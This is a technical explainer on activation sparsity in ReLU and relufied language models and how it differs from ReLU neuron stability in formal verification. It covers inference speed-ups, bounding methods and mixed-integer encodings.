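# Activation sparsity on typical inputs and ReLU neuron stability over an input region

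## Zeros at one input and a fixed phase over a set of inputs

A neural network that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU) has high activation sparsity if most of its neurons output zero on a typical input. Software that runs the network can then skip the arithmetic that uses those zeros. A neuron is stable if it stays on one side of its threshold for every input in a specified set. Software that proves facts about the network can then treat that neuron as a linear function over that set. A network with 90% zeros on a typical input may not be easy to prove things about, even though both properties have to do with ReLUs that are off.

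### Neurons, phases and patterns

Each neuron in a feed-forward network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result z, which is called the pre-activation. The ReLU function, max(0, z), has two linear pieces, and the neuron's phase is the piece that z falls on. The neuron is inactive when z is negative, with output 0, and active when z is positive, with output z. At z = 0 the pieces meet, and either label applies.

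Take a layer of three neurons that all read one number x between 0 and 1, and suppose the network adds up their outputs:

- A outputs ReLU(x − 0.9)
- B outputs ReLU(x + 1)
- C outputs ReLU(−x − 0.3)

At x = 0.2 the pre-activations are −0.7, 1.2 and −0.5, so A is inactive, B active and C inactive. This list of phases is the activation pattern at x = 0.2. At x = 0.95 the pre-activations are 0.05, 1.95 and −1.25, so the pattern differs only in that A is active. A neuron's margin at an input is the distance of its pre-activation from zero. A's margin is 0.7 at the first input and 0.05 at the second.

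Three neurons could produce 2³ = 8 patterns, but only two occur for x in [0, 1]. The network is linear within each pattern, computing x + 1 up to x = 0.9 and 2x + 0.1 from there on. In general, each pattern that can occur corresponds to a linear region, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of these regions as one measure of how hard it is to optimise over a network.

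### Why people put ReLU into models that lack it

Many current language models have no ReLU. They mostly use SiLU or GELU, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, and these smooth functions shrink negative pre-activations without clipping them to exactly zero. SiLU is z·σ(z), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the more general z·σ(βz) approaches ReLU as β grows. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) introduced the term relufication for replacing the smooth function with ReLU in a trained model and fine-tuning until most of the lost accuracy returns. The purpose is to reduce computation and memory traffic during inference. When a neuron outputs exactly zero, the matching row of the next weight matrix contributes nothing, so it doesn't have to be loaded or multiplied.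 In the Falcon 7B model that Mirzadeh and colleagues relufied, the share of zeros entering that matrix rose from 1% to 94%. *Stochastic activations* (2025) describes a later variant that switches from SiLU to ReLU only for the last 5% or 10% of the training steps. The swap often takes additional training, which Szatkowski and colleagues warn can degrade the model.

### What complete verification asks

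Verification asks for a proof about a whole set of inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a single problem instance as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical instance takes one image of a handwritten digit and every image that differs from it by at most ε in any pixel, with the claim that the network gives all of them the same label. The set of permitted inputs is the input region, X. If f(x) is a quantity that is non-negative whenever the output is acceptable, the claim reads

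f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

A verifier is sound if its proofs and counterexamples are correct. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines a verifier as complete if it reaches a proof or a counterexample for any network in a finite amount of time. An incomplete method can end in a state that *FAME* (2026) calls "don't know", where the claim is true but the method's estimates are too loose to prove it. A complete method can still take very long, so the competition stops every run at its time limit. It gives ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The largest network in the 2026 edition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the Falcon model above.

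A network whose phases are all known is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to check. The leading complete verifiers use this fact through branch and bound, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The verifier picks a ReLU whose phase is undetermined, splits the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and keeps splitting wherever the result is inconclusive. With U undetermined neurons, the worst case grows as 2 to the power U, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). Each neuron that provably keeps one phase lowers that exponent by one, and the verifier needs no binary variable for it.

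### An average over data, and a claim about every input

Let the network have N ReLU neurons, and write zᵢ(x) for the pre-activation of neuron i at input x. The share of zeros at a single input is

s(x) = (1/N) · (number of neurons i with zᵢ(x) ≤ 0).

Activation sparsity is the mean of s(x) over inputs drawn from some data distribution D:

S = E[s(x)] = (1/N) · Σᵢ P(zᵢ(x) ≤ 0), with x drawn from D.

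Exchanging the order of the two averages gives the right-hand form, which shows that S is the average, over neurons, of how often each one is off. In practice, people estimate S from a sample. *BitSparse* (2026) gives a mean of 92.73% for Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with a squared ReLU (which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU), and the lowest mean in any of the 256 evaluation batches was 91.76%. These figures could come from a network in which every neuron is on for about 7% of the tokens, or from one in which about 7% of the neurons are always on and the rest never are. The small variation across batches does not distinguish the two cases, because each batch figure is also an average over all the neurons.

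Stability has no distribution in its definition. It has the region X, and Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, state it with a "for all":

- neuron i is stably inactive on X if ∀x ∈ X: zᵢ(x) ≤ 0
- neuron i is stably active on X if ∀x ∈ X: zᵢ(x) ≥ 0

A stable neuron satisfies one of these conditions. An unstable neuron satisfies neither, so X contains two inputs x and x′ with zᵢ(x) < 0 < zᵢ(x′). Stability requires the neuron to be in the same phase for every input in X. Every ReLU neuron is in some phase at each input, so knowing only this is no use to a verifier.

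So a single input, however improbable, can make a neuron unstable while leaving S unchanged. The region also usually contains inputs that appear in no dataset. For an image x, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) takes X to be all images within ε of x in every pixel, including patterns of noise that no camera would record. Boetius and colleagues make the same distinction for a network's outputs, treating the probability of an unsafe output under a given input distribution and the absence of any unsafe output on a set as separate problems.

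Aggregated sparsity, a measure from Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the share of neurons that have stayed at zero on every one of the first t tokens. It resembles stability because each neuron must stay at zero across a set of inputs. But like activation sparsity, it is measured only on a finite list of inputs that have been run, so the next token can lower the share.

### The two properties on the interval from 0 to 1

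The neurons A, B and C from the earlier example show how much the properties can differ even when both definitions cover the same inputs. Here the region is the interval [0, 1], and the data are uniform on it.

| Neuron | Range of z on [0, 1] | Share of inputs with output 0 | Stable on [0, 1]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(x − 0.9) | −0.9 to 0.1 | 90% | no |
| B: ReLU(x + 1) | 1 to 2 | 0% | yes, active |
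| C: ReLU(−x − 0.3) | −1.3 to −0.3 | 100% | yes, inactive |

A is off on nine inputs out of ten, which raises measured sparsity, but an exact verifier must still consider both of its phases because it is on for the last tenth of the interval. Changing the 0.9 to 0.999 would raise its share of zeros to 99.9% and leave it just as unstable. B contributes nothing to sparsity, but the verifier has only one phase to consider because B equals x + 1 on this interval. Sparsity and stability agree only for C.

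Sparsity also depends on the dataset and stability on the input region, so either can change without the other. If the region shrinks to [0, 0.5], A becomes stably inactive, with the same network and data. If the region stays at [0, 1] but the data come only from between 0.95 and 1, A's share of zeros drops from 90% to 0%, and A remains unstable. A sparsity figure therefore means little without its dataset, as does a count of stable neurons without its region.

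### Weight sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, and one can compute it from the stored weights without running the network. The example network has six weights, three going into the neurons and three coming out. None of them is zero, so the network's weight sparsity is 0%, but its activation sparsity on uniform data is 63%. Conversely, a layer can have mostly zero weights and, with positive biases, output no zeros. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, uses the term "ephemeral sparsity" for zeros in the activations. These zeros come and go with the input, while a pruned weight stays at zero.

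Weight sparsity also helps exact verification, so it is easy to confuse with activation sparsity here. Many exact verifiers use a solver for linear or mixed-integer programs, and zero weights leave the solver with fewer variables. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. After adversarial training alone (training on deliberately perturbed images), the verifier could prove robustness for 19% of the images, with a limit of one hour per image. It was so slow that they tried only the first 100. When they added a penalty on the size of the weights and then removed the small ones, the verifier could prove robustness for 89%, with a limit of two minutes per image. They treat ReLU stability as a separate property with its own training method. Activation sparsity is different from both weight sparsity and ReLU stability, so readers who see the claim that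 "sparsity speeds up verification" should check which kind of sparsity the writer means.

### Unstable neurons and undecided ones

A verifier can rarely determine whether a neuron is stable. Zhong and colleagues show that deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time in the worst case. The verifier instead computes bounds l and u such that l ≤ zᵢ(x) ≤ u for every x in X. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is stably inactive, and if l ≥ 0, it is stably active. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier must treat it as unstable even if it is stable.

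A neuron can be stable even when a verifier's bounds leave it undecided. Suppose a neuron D in a second layer takes the output of B and subtracts both the output of another neuron, ReLU(x), and 0.5. On [0, 1] its pre-activation is (x + 1) − x − 0.5, which is 0.5 at every input. A fast method that bounds each term separately uses only the ranges of B, from 1 to 2, and of the other neuron, from 0 to 1, so it bounds D's pre-activation between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct, but they allow both signs, so the verifier has to branch on D even though D is stably active, unless it computes tighter bounds.

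Many papers call a ReLU "unstable" when the computed bounds leave its status undecided. Davis and colleagues use the word this way, and Zhou and colleagues also define it through the bounds. Xiao and colleagues start from the signs that a neuron actually takes over the region and then "rephrase" the condition in terms of computed bounds, but the second condition is stricter, and D would fail it. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the stable ReLUs are those "which we can show to be" always active or always inactive, and the unstable ones are those that can be either, depending on the input. Under loose bounds, a neuron like D belongs to neither group, because its phase is fixed but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

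*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) calls undecided neurons "ambiguous", and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls them "undetermined". Both names are less likely to mislead than "unstable". *SEEV* (2024) uses "unstable" differently, for a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero at a single given input. Elsewhere, a published count of unstable neurons is usually a count of undecided ones. If the bounds are sound, the number of truly unstable neurons is at most that count and may be lower.

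## Measuring activation sparsity and what it saves at inference

Anyone who can run a model can measure its activation sparsity by feeding it text and counting the zero activations, without computing bounds or proving anything. The count depends on a few choices that a sparsity percentage alone doesn't show, and the time saved at inference depends on much more than that percentage.

### Counting the zeros

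Most language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, in which each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the tokens before it, with feed-forward networks (FFNs), which process each token separately. The ReLUs are in the FFNs. In the older design, a matrix called the up projection turns the token's vector x into several thousand pre-activations, the ReLU clips them, and a second matrix, the down projection, turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Most recent models add a third matrix, the gate:

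h = ReLU(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up)

y = h·W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. We count the zeros in h, the vector that enters the down projection. When a neuron's gate is off, its entry in h is zero, whatever the up projection computes.

In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) average the share of zeros in h over all layers and a large sample of text from their own training data. Their models were sparser on rigidly formatted instruction data than on other text. Mirzadeh and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, so a difference of a few percentage points between the two papers may come from the choice of text. Sparsity also depends on the stage of training. *BitSparse* reports that sparsity in a small language model with a squared ReLU was about 50% at the start of training and 82% later on. The initial 50% is what one would expect if random weights make positive and negative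 pre-activations equally common.

Individual tokens can also differ a lot from the average. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5,632 neurons in each FFN, of which fewer than 30 were active on an average token. Within a layer, the highest count for a single token was often more than ten times the average. Fragments of web links and of contractions ("doesn", "couldn") activated the fewest neurons, while words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. The first few tokens of a sequence also activated far more neurons than later ones, so activations will probably look less sparse in a sample of short prompts than in a sample of long documents.

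Reported sparsity also depends on what counts as a zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues report 0% for Llama 7B, as expected for a model that uses SiLU. But Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, report 40% for its successor, Llama-2-7B, which also uses SiLU. That figure must include values that are small but not zero. Other researchers set small activations to zero and measure how much the model's performance drops. Szatkowski and colleagues call the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy its "critical" sparsity. A model can have high critical sparsity even if it outputs no zeros as trained.

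An inference engine can use both exact zeros and near-zeros if the accuracy holds up. The difference matters more for verification, because a SiLU output close to zero is still a curved function of z, with no linear phase that a proof can use. To be comparable with a count of stable neurons, a sparsity figure should therefore include only exact zeros, measured in the network that the verifier will receive.

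### Why a zero lets the engine skip a row

The down projection multiplies each entry of h by the matching row of its matrix and adds up the results:

y = Σᵢ hᵢ · (row i of W_down)

If hᵢ is zero, row i contributes nothing to y. The neurons A, B and C from the earlier example output 0, 1.2 and 0 at x = 0.2, so a down projection after them would need only B's row, multiplied by 1.2, to compute y exactly.

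Most of the benefit comes from not fetching those rows. When a model generates text one token at a time, it does little arithmetic with each weight it loads, and Mirzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that moving weights takes about 99.3% of total time. If the matrix is stored row by row, the engine can skip a contiguous block of memory for each zero activation. Scattered zeros among the weights are harder for hardware to exploit.

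However, the engine must identify the zero entries before it can skip them, which normally requires computing all the pre-activations. This limits the savings. In OPT 6.7B, an older language model that has used ReLU from the start, 97% of the entries entering the down projection are zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues calculate that skipping them reduces the work per token only from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations, because the down projection is about 30% of the computation.

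A gated FFN does better, since a closed gate makes both the matching column of the up projection and the matching row of the down projection unnecessary. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, work out the ceiling. The three matrices are the same size. The engine computes the gate in full and a share 1 − s of each of the other two, so the reduction in the FFN's arithmetic is

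3 / (1 + 2(1 − s)) = 3 / (3 − 2s).

At 90% sparsity the saving is 2.5×, and at 100% it is only 3×. Exceeding that limit requires finding the zeros with less computation. One option is a predictor, a small network that estimates which neurons will be active. *Spark Transformer* (2025) builds the prediction into the FFN, using only the first r entries of the token's vector to estimate which neurons matter and keeping a fixed number k of them. If a predictor misses a neuron that should have been active, the output changes.

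### Relufication and its successors

Mirzadeh and colleagues relufied models in two stages. In stage 1, they replaced the FFN's activation function with ReLU and fine-tuned on 30 billion tokens. In stage 2, with a budget of 50 billion tokens, they added ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors entering the attention layers and the FFNs. These ReLUs put zeros in the inputs to matrices that account for about another 55% of the computation. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning was 3–5% of the length of Llama's original training.

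| Model | Zeros entering the down projection | Billion operations per token | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

Both models lost about two points of accuracy on average by the end of stage 2, but some tasks lost more. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 67.6%. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect further fine-tuning to narrow the gap. They mostly report savings as operation counts, which they defend as a reasonable stand-in for time, rather than timings of the relufied models. Stage 2 also makes more work for a verifier, because each ReLU it inserts adds another phase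 to determine.

Falcon ended up much sparser than Llama because Llama had many more pre-activations above zero before the swap. Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of pre-activations in either model, so the sparsity after the swap was roughly the share of pre-activations that had already been negative. Anyone considering relufication can therefore estimate the resulting sparsity before any training by counting the original model's negative pre-activations.

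It also suggested a way to get more zeros out of Llama. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − b), where x now stands for the pre-activation and b is a constant that they read off its distribution. With b = 1, about 95% of Llama's pre-activations fell below the cutoff. They found accuracy on a par with plain ReLU, and the high sparsity lasted through fine-tuning. (The shift also changes every neuron's margin, which matters for stability.)

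Later results for the shifted ReLU have been less favorable. Song, Han and colleagues could not reproduce the reported sparsity, although their tests included a much smaller shift of 0.1. *Turbo Sparse* reports 71% sparsity for a Llama-2-7B with a shifted ReLU, against 67% with a plain one. When Lomeli and colleagues compared several activation functions, the shifted ReLU gave the most zeros but greatly increased prediction error. A large enough shift will always produce zeros, but the claim that it does so with little loss in model quality rests on the original Llama experiment.

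ProSparse, the method of Song, Han and colleagues, gets its extra zeros mainly by training for them. After the swap to ReLU, they add an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in h, and raise λ gradually over several stages. At the end they set outputs below a small positive threshold to zero. This brought Llama-2-7B to 89.32% sparsity, of which the threshold contributed only the last 1.2 points. Average performance was 38.46%, slightly above the original model's 37.96%. The gradual schedule seems to matter, because with λ held constant and the same number of training tokens, sparsity was similar but performance was only 36.34%. The whole process used about 89 billion tokens.

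*Turbo Sparse* changes the architecture instead. Song, Xie and colleagues noticed that earlier conversions left the up projection alone, although many of its outputs were negative, and they applied a ReLU there as well:

h = ReLU(x·W_gate) ⊙ ReLU(x·W_up)

An entry of h is now zero if either factor is zero. If the two were independent, each would need to be zero only about 68% of the time to give 90% zeros in h. They continued training Mistral-7B in this form on 150 billion tokens and measured 90% sparsity. In Mixtral, which sends each token to two of its eight sub-networks, the sparsity was 85% within the sub-networks in use, or about 97% with the idle ones included. The converted models scored higher than the originals on average, but the new training data was rich in mathematics and code, and one of the largest gains was on a test of school mathematics, so the scores don't isolate the effect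 of the activation. In a cleaner comparison, they trained two small models from scratch on the same data, one with the double ReLU and one with the usual smooth gate, and the two performed almost equally well.

### Recent sparsity levels and measured speed-ups

By 2026, models could be trained to a chosen activation sparsity of about 90%. Lomeli and colleagues, at Meta, switch the activation function partway through training and add an L1 penalty. The penalty's weight rises by 3% at every step where sparsity is below the target and falls when it is above. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, this made 89% of activations zero and increased prediction error on held-out text by 0.68%. Plain relufication with the same training budget reached 76% sparsity with a 0.65% increase in error. The method also reached about 90% sparsity on an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, but scores on a set of twelve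 tasks fell by 1.6 points.

Their activation outputs zero for negative z and keeps the SiLU curve, z·σ(z), for positive z, which disrupts the model less than switching to a ReLU would. The zeros are exact, so the inference engine can skip those neurons just as it would with a ReLU. But active neurons are not linear in z, so the converted model is not the piecewise-linear network that exact ReLU verifiers require, however sparse it is.

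Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, went further by training from scratch with ReLU and a mild L1 penalty. Their four models, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, all exceeded 99% sparsity, and their task accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of models trained without the penalty. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It uses a compressed copy of the weights to estimate which neurons matter for each token and computes only those, so it imposes sparsity on the model by approximation.

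The measured speed-ups follow a different order from the sparsity levels:

| Method | Sparsity | What the timing covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSparse, Llama-2-13B | 88% | text generation, with a predictor | 4.52× |
| *Turbo Sparse* | 85–90% | text generation, average | 2.83× |
| *Prox* | 70% | text generation, end to end | up to 1.99× |
| Lomeli and colleagues, standard gate | 90% | whole model on a CPU | 1.53× |
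| Lomeli and colleagues, standard gate | 90% | FFN only, on a GPU | 2.06× |
| Cetin and colleagues | over 99% | whole model on GPUs, in batches | 1.17× to 1.21× |

The largest speedup comes from comparing PowerInfer, an engine built for sparse models, with llama.cpp, which doesn't use sparsity, so it also includes the effect of every other difference between the two programs. In the same comparison, an ordinary relufied Llama-2-13B with 72% zeros already ran 3.43× faster, so going from 72% to 88% added a further factor of about 1.3. PowerInfer also relies on a predictor, which missed 9% of the active neurons. With exact GPU code, Song, Han and colleagues measured speedups of at most 2.44× and 1.70× on the two FFN steps that can skip work, and those steps are only part of the model.

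Cetin and colleagues point out that standard sparse matrix routines often run slower on GPUs than dense ones, despite doing far less arithmetic. GPUs are very efficient at multiplying full matrices, while a sparse routine has to list the active neurons for each token, and the lists have different lengths. The code by Cetin and colleagues builds these lists in small blocks during the gate multiplication, which avoids an extra pass over the data. Szatkowski and colleagues note that with a good enough routine, the time for a sparse multiplication falls roughly in proportion to sparsity. The time for attention and the gate does not fall with it.

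Lomeli and colleagues greatly reduce the gate's computation by replacing its matrix with the product of two thin matrices plus a fixed pattern of ones. They move the saved parameters to the other two matrices. At 90% sparsity, this raised the GPU speed-up from 2.06× to 3.31×, above the 3× ceiling of the ordinary design. A model has to be trained with the new gate from the beginning to get this result without losing parameters.

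### Neurons that stay unused over many tokens

Everything so far concerns one token at a time. Aggregated sparsity, the share of neurons still unused after t tokens, shows how far the sets of active neurons overlap. Suppose that a layer has sparsity s, that all its neurons are equally likely to be active, and that each token draws its active neurons independently of the others. A given neuron is off on one token with probability s and off on all t tokens with probability

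s × s × … × s = sᵗ.

With s = 0.97 and t = 150, this is about 0.01, so about 1% of the neurons should remain unused after 150 tokens. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found that an average of about 50% remained unused in OPT-6.7B on prompts from Wikipedia text.

They attribute the difference to reuse, because once a prompt has activated a neuron, later tokens tend to activate the same one. But the formula also assumes that all neurons in a layer are active equally often, and unequal rates also raise the expected unused share. If neuron i is active on a share pᵢ of tokens, independently from token to token, the expected unused share is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ over the neurons, which is larger than sᵗ whenever the pᵢ differ. Suppose half the neurons in a layer are never active and the other half are each active on 6% of tokens. The layer's sparsity is 97%, and about half of it is still unused after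 150 tokens, even without any reuse. The 50% figure could therefore mean that each prompt activates its own set of neurons, or that some neurons are rarely active on any prompt and, in the extreme case, never active on a whole corpus. Distinguishing the two requires counting activations across many prompts.

Either way, an engine can use the overlap to load fewer weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran OPT-6.7B normally for 128 tokens, then alternated between blocks of normal generation and blocks in which the engine loaded no new rows of the down projection. With 16-token blocks, the model's predictions became only slightly worse. They worsened much more when the engine kept a random set of rows instead.

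A second use is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes γ tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then needs every neuron that is active on any of the γ tokens, so what counts is the aggregated sparsity over γ tokens, a(γ). If one run of the small model costs a fraction c of a run of the large one, skipping the unused neurons speeds up the procedure by a factor of

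(cγ + 1) / (cγ + 1 − a(γ)).

Mirzadeh and colleagues report a gain of 1.27× for γ = 16, compared with 1.20× if active neurons were random. For γ = 64, the gain was still 1.14×, while random activity would have given almost no gain.

### What happens in large batches

Services with many users generate text for many of them at once, so that each weight they load can be used for the whole batch. The engine must load a row if any token in the batch uses it, so the usable sparsity is the share of neurons that are off for every token in the batch. Under the same independence assumption, this share is sᴮ for a batch of B. At 97% sparsity, the engine can skip 78% of the rows in a batch of 8, but only 14% in a batch of 64. Reuse within a prompt doesn't help, because these tokens come from different conversations. The *BitSparse* figures for individual batches are averages over tokens, so they don't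 measure usable sparsity.

Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, measured the effect in OPT-66B, a larger model from the same family as OPT-6.7B. The share of neurons in use grew with the batch, and more so in the deeper layers. Early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, because an average token activates less than 1% of their neurons. (With 99% sparsity, the independence formula would still leave about half the rows unused in a batch of 64.)

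Shrestha and colleagues conclude that savings for large batches should come from attention instead. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. Each conversation needs its own attention computation, so skipping its less important heads works the same at any batch size. In the OPT models, they combined this with FFN sparsity and generated up to 2.2× as many tokens per second as the dense version, and up to twice as many as a method that relies on conventional activation sparsity. In the Llama models, they skipped only heads and left the FFN dense.

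FFN sparsity can still save arithmetic in a batch. Even if the batch as a whole needs nearly every row loaded, each token needs only a few of them, so the engine can skip the rest when computing that token. Cetin and colleagues do this by giving every token its own list of active neurons. Their batched runs show speed-ups of 17% to 21%, which is modest given that more than 99% of the activations are zero.

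An inference engineer needs few neurons to be active on each token, but they can be different neurons each time. When the engine generates one sequence at a time, it can skip the loading and arithmetic for a neuron that is active on 3% of tokens on the other 97%, whichever tokens those are. If the same neurons were off on every possible input, the engineer could delete them and run a smaller dense model, without predictors or sparse routines.

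## Finding stable neurons and removing their binary variables

An exact verifier looks for stable neurons before it starts searching for a proof. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the input region X.
2. Compute bounds l and u on each neuron's pre-activation z over X.
3. Use the signs of l and u to sort the neurons into stably inactive, stably active and undecided.
4. Write the network as a set of constraints for a solver. A stably inactive neuron becomes the constant 0, a stably active one becomes z, and each undecided one gets a binary variable.

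The verifier computes bounds layer by layer, because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before. Loose bounds in early layers therefore make the bounds in later layers looser.

A neuron that is stable on X is also stable on any smaller region inside X, so shrinking the region can only add stable neurons. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the effect of the region on solve time, using a small classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. With bounds computed only for images within ε of the given one, the average solve time was 0.08 seconds per image. It rose to 56 seconds when the bounds covered every possible image and the limit of ε was imposed only afterwards, although the claim to prove was the same.

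### Four constraints for an undecided ReLU

Let h be the neuron's output and a its binary variable, with a = 1 for active and a = 0 for inactive. The encoding used by Tjeng and colleagues is

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, and together with the first it gives h = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so this case covers only inputs that leave the neuron inactive. The fourth reduces to z ≥ l, which already holds.

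If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to z ≤ u. So if the bounds already determine the neuron's phase, the verifier can write h = 0 or h = z directly and omit the binary variable.

A solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two constraints gives

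h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

This is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU and many points that aren't on it. For neuron A from the first example, where l = −0.9 and u = 0.1, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.09 at z = 0, although the true output there is 0.

The size of the triangle depends on l and u, so tighter bounds help even when the neuron stays undecided. Several earlier encodings replaced both bounds with one constant M, the larger of −l and u. For A, M would be 0.9, and the triangle would allow outputs up to 0.45 at z = 0. When Tjeng and colleagues made this substitution in their verifier, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds.

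### Why 2^U is a poor forecast of solve time

With U undecided neurons, the solver must in the worst case try all 2^U settings of their binary variables, solving a linear program for each. It usually tries very few, because it solves the relaxed problem first. If the minimum of f in the relaxed problem is non-negative, the claim f(x) ≥ 0 holds and the solver stops. Otherwise it branches on a binary variable, and it drops a branch as soon as the relaxed problem there has a non-negative minimum or no solution.

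The small digit classifier above had an average of 121 undecided neurons per image, which allows about 2.7 × 10³⁶ on/off combinations. The solver explored an average of two nodes in its search tree, and none for at least half the images.

Tjeng and colleagues compared five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1. In the table, "certified" training means training to minimize a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

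| Network | Training | ReLUs | Undecided | Labels ruled out early | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | certified, linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | certified, linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | certified, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

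The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to the time. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, and one takes almost 40 times as long as the other. The undecided count does better, and it explains the difference between those two. But the network with one hidden layer has slightly fewer undecided neurons than the large convolutional one and takes nearly seven times as long. (About a sixth of its images also ran into the 20-minute limit, so its true average is higher.)

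One reason is that the solver can drop a wrong label from the problem if the bounds show that the label can never get the top score. The fifth column shows that it could drop about seven of the nine wrong labels for the large network and none for the one with a single hidden layer. The tightness of the triangles and weight sparsity also matter. The solver may never need to split an undecided neuron that has little influence on the output, but a few influential ones can take it hours to resolve.

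Many of the stable neurons in these networks are active, like B in the earlier example. In the adversarially trained convolutional network, the bounds showed that 70% of the ReLUs were stably active and 18% were stably inactive. In the certified network with the same architecture, 32% were stably active and 65% were stably inactive.

### Bounding the same neuron in three ways

The undecided count depends on how hard the verifier works at its bounds. Take one input x in [−1, 1], two identical first-layer neurons with outputs h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation

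z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2.

The two outputs always cancel, so z is −0.2 at every input and the neuron is stably inactive. Three common methods give different answers:

| Method | Bounds on z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.2 to 0.8 | undecided |
| Linear relaxation | −0.7 to 0.3 | undecided |
| Exact | −0.2 to −0.2 | stably inactive |

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, as the fast method did for neuron D earlier. Both outputs range from 0 to 1, so the upper bound is 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

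Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection to x. It replaces each ReLU with its triangle, which for l = −1 and u = 1 means that h lies between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. The largest possible difference h₁ − h₂ is then (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at x = 0, so z is at most 0.3. The relaxation uses the same x for both neurons, but it still allows h₁ to take its upper bound while h₂ takes its lower bound.

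The exact method checks every combination of phases for the two neurons. If both are active, z = x − x − 0.2 = −0.2, and if both are inactive, z = 0 − 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. If only one is active, x must be 0, so z is again −0.2. The upper bound on z is negative in all four cases, so the neuron that takes z as input needs no binary variable in the final problem.

Many fast verifiers replace the linear program in the middle method with one line above each ReLU and one below, which they carry through the network. The resulting bound depends on which lines they choose. If the line below h₂ is αx, with α between 0 and 1, the upper bound on z is 0.3 + |0.5 − α|. The best slope, α = 0.5, gives 0.3, the same bound as the linear program. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is 0.8, no better than interval arithmetic.

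Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times. Linear relaxation with a solver requires solving up to two linear programs per neuron. Exact bounds require solving up to two mixed-integer problems per neuron, each containing the binary variables of the earlier layers, so computing exact bounds for every neuron can be harder than the original verification problem.

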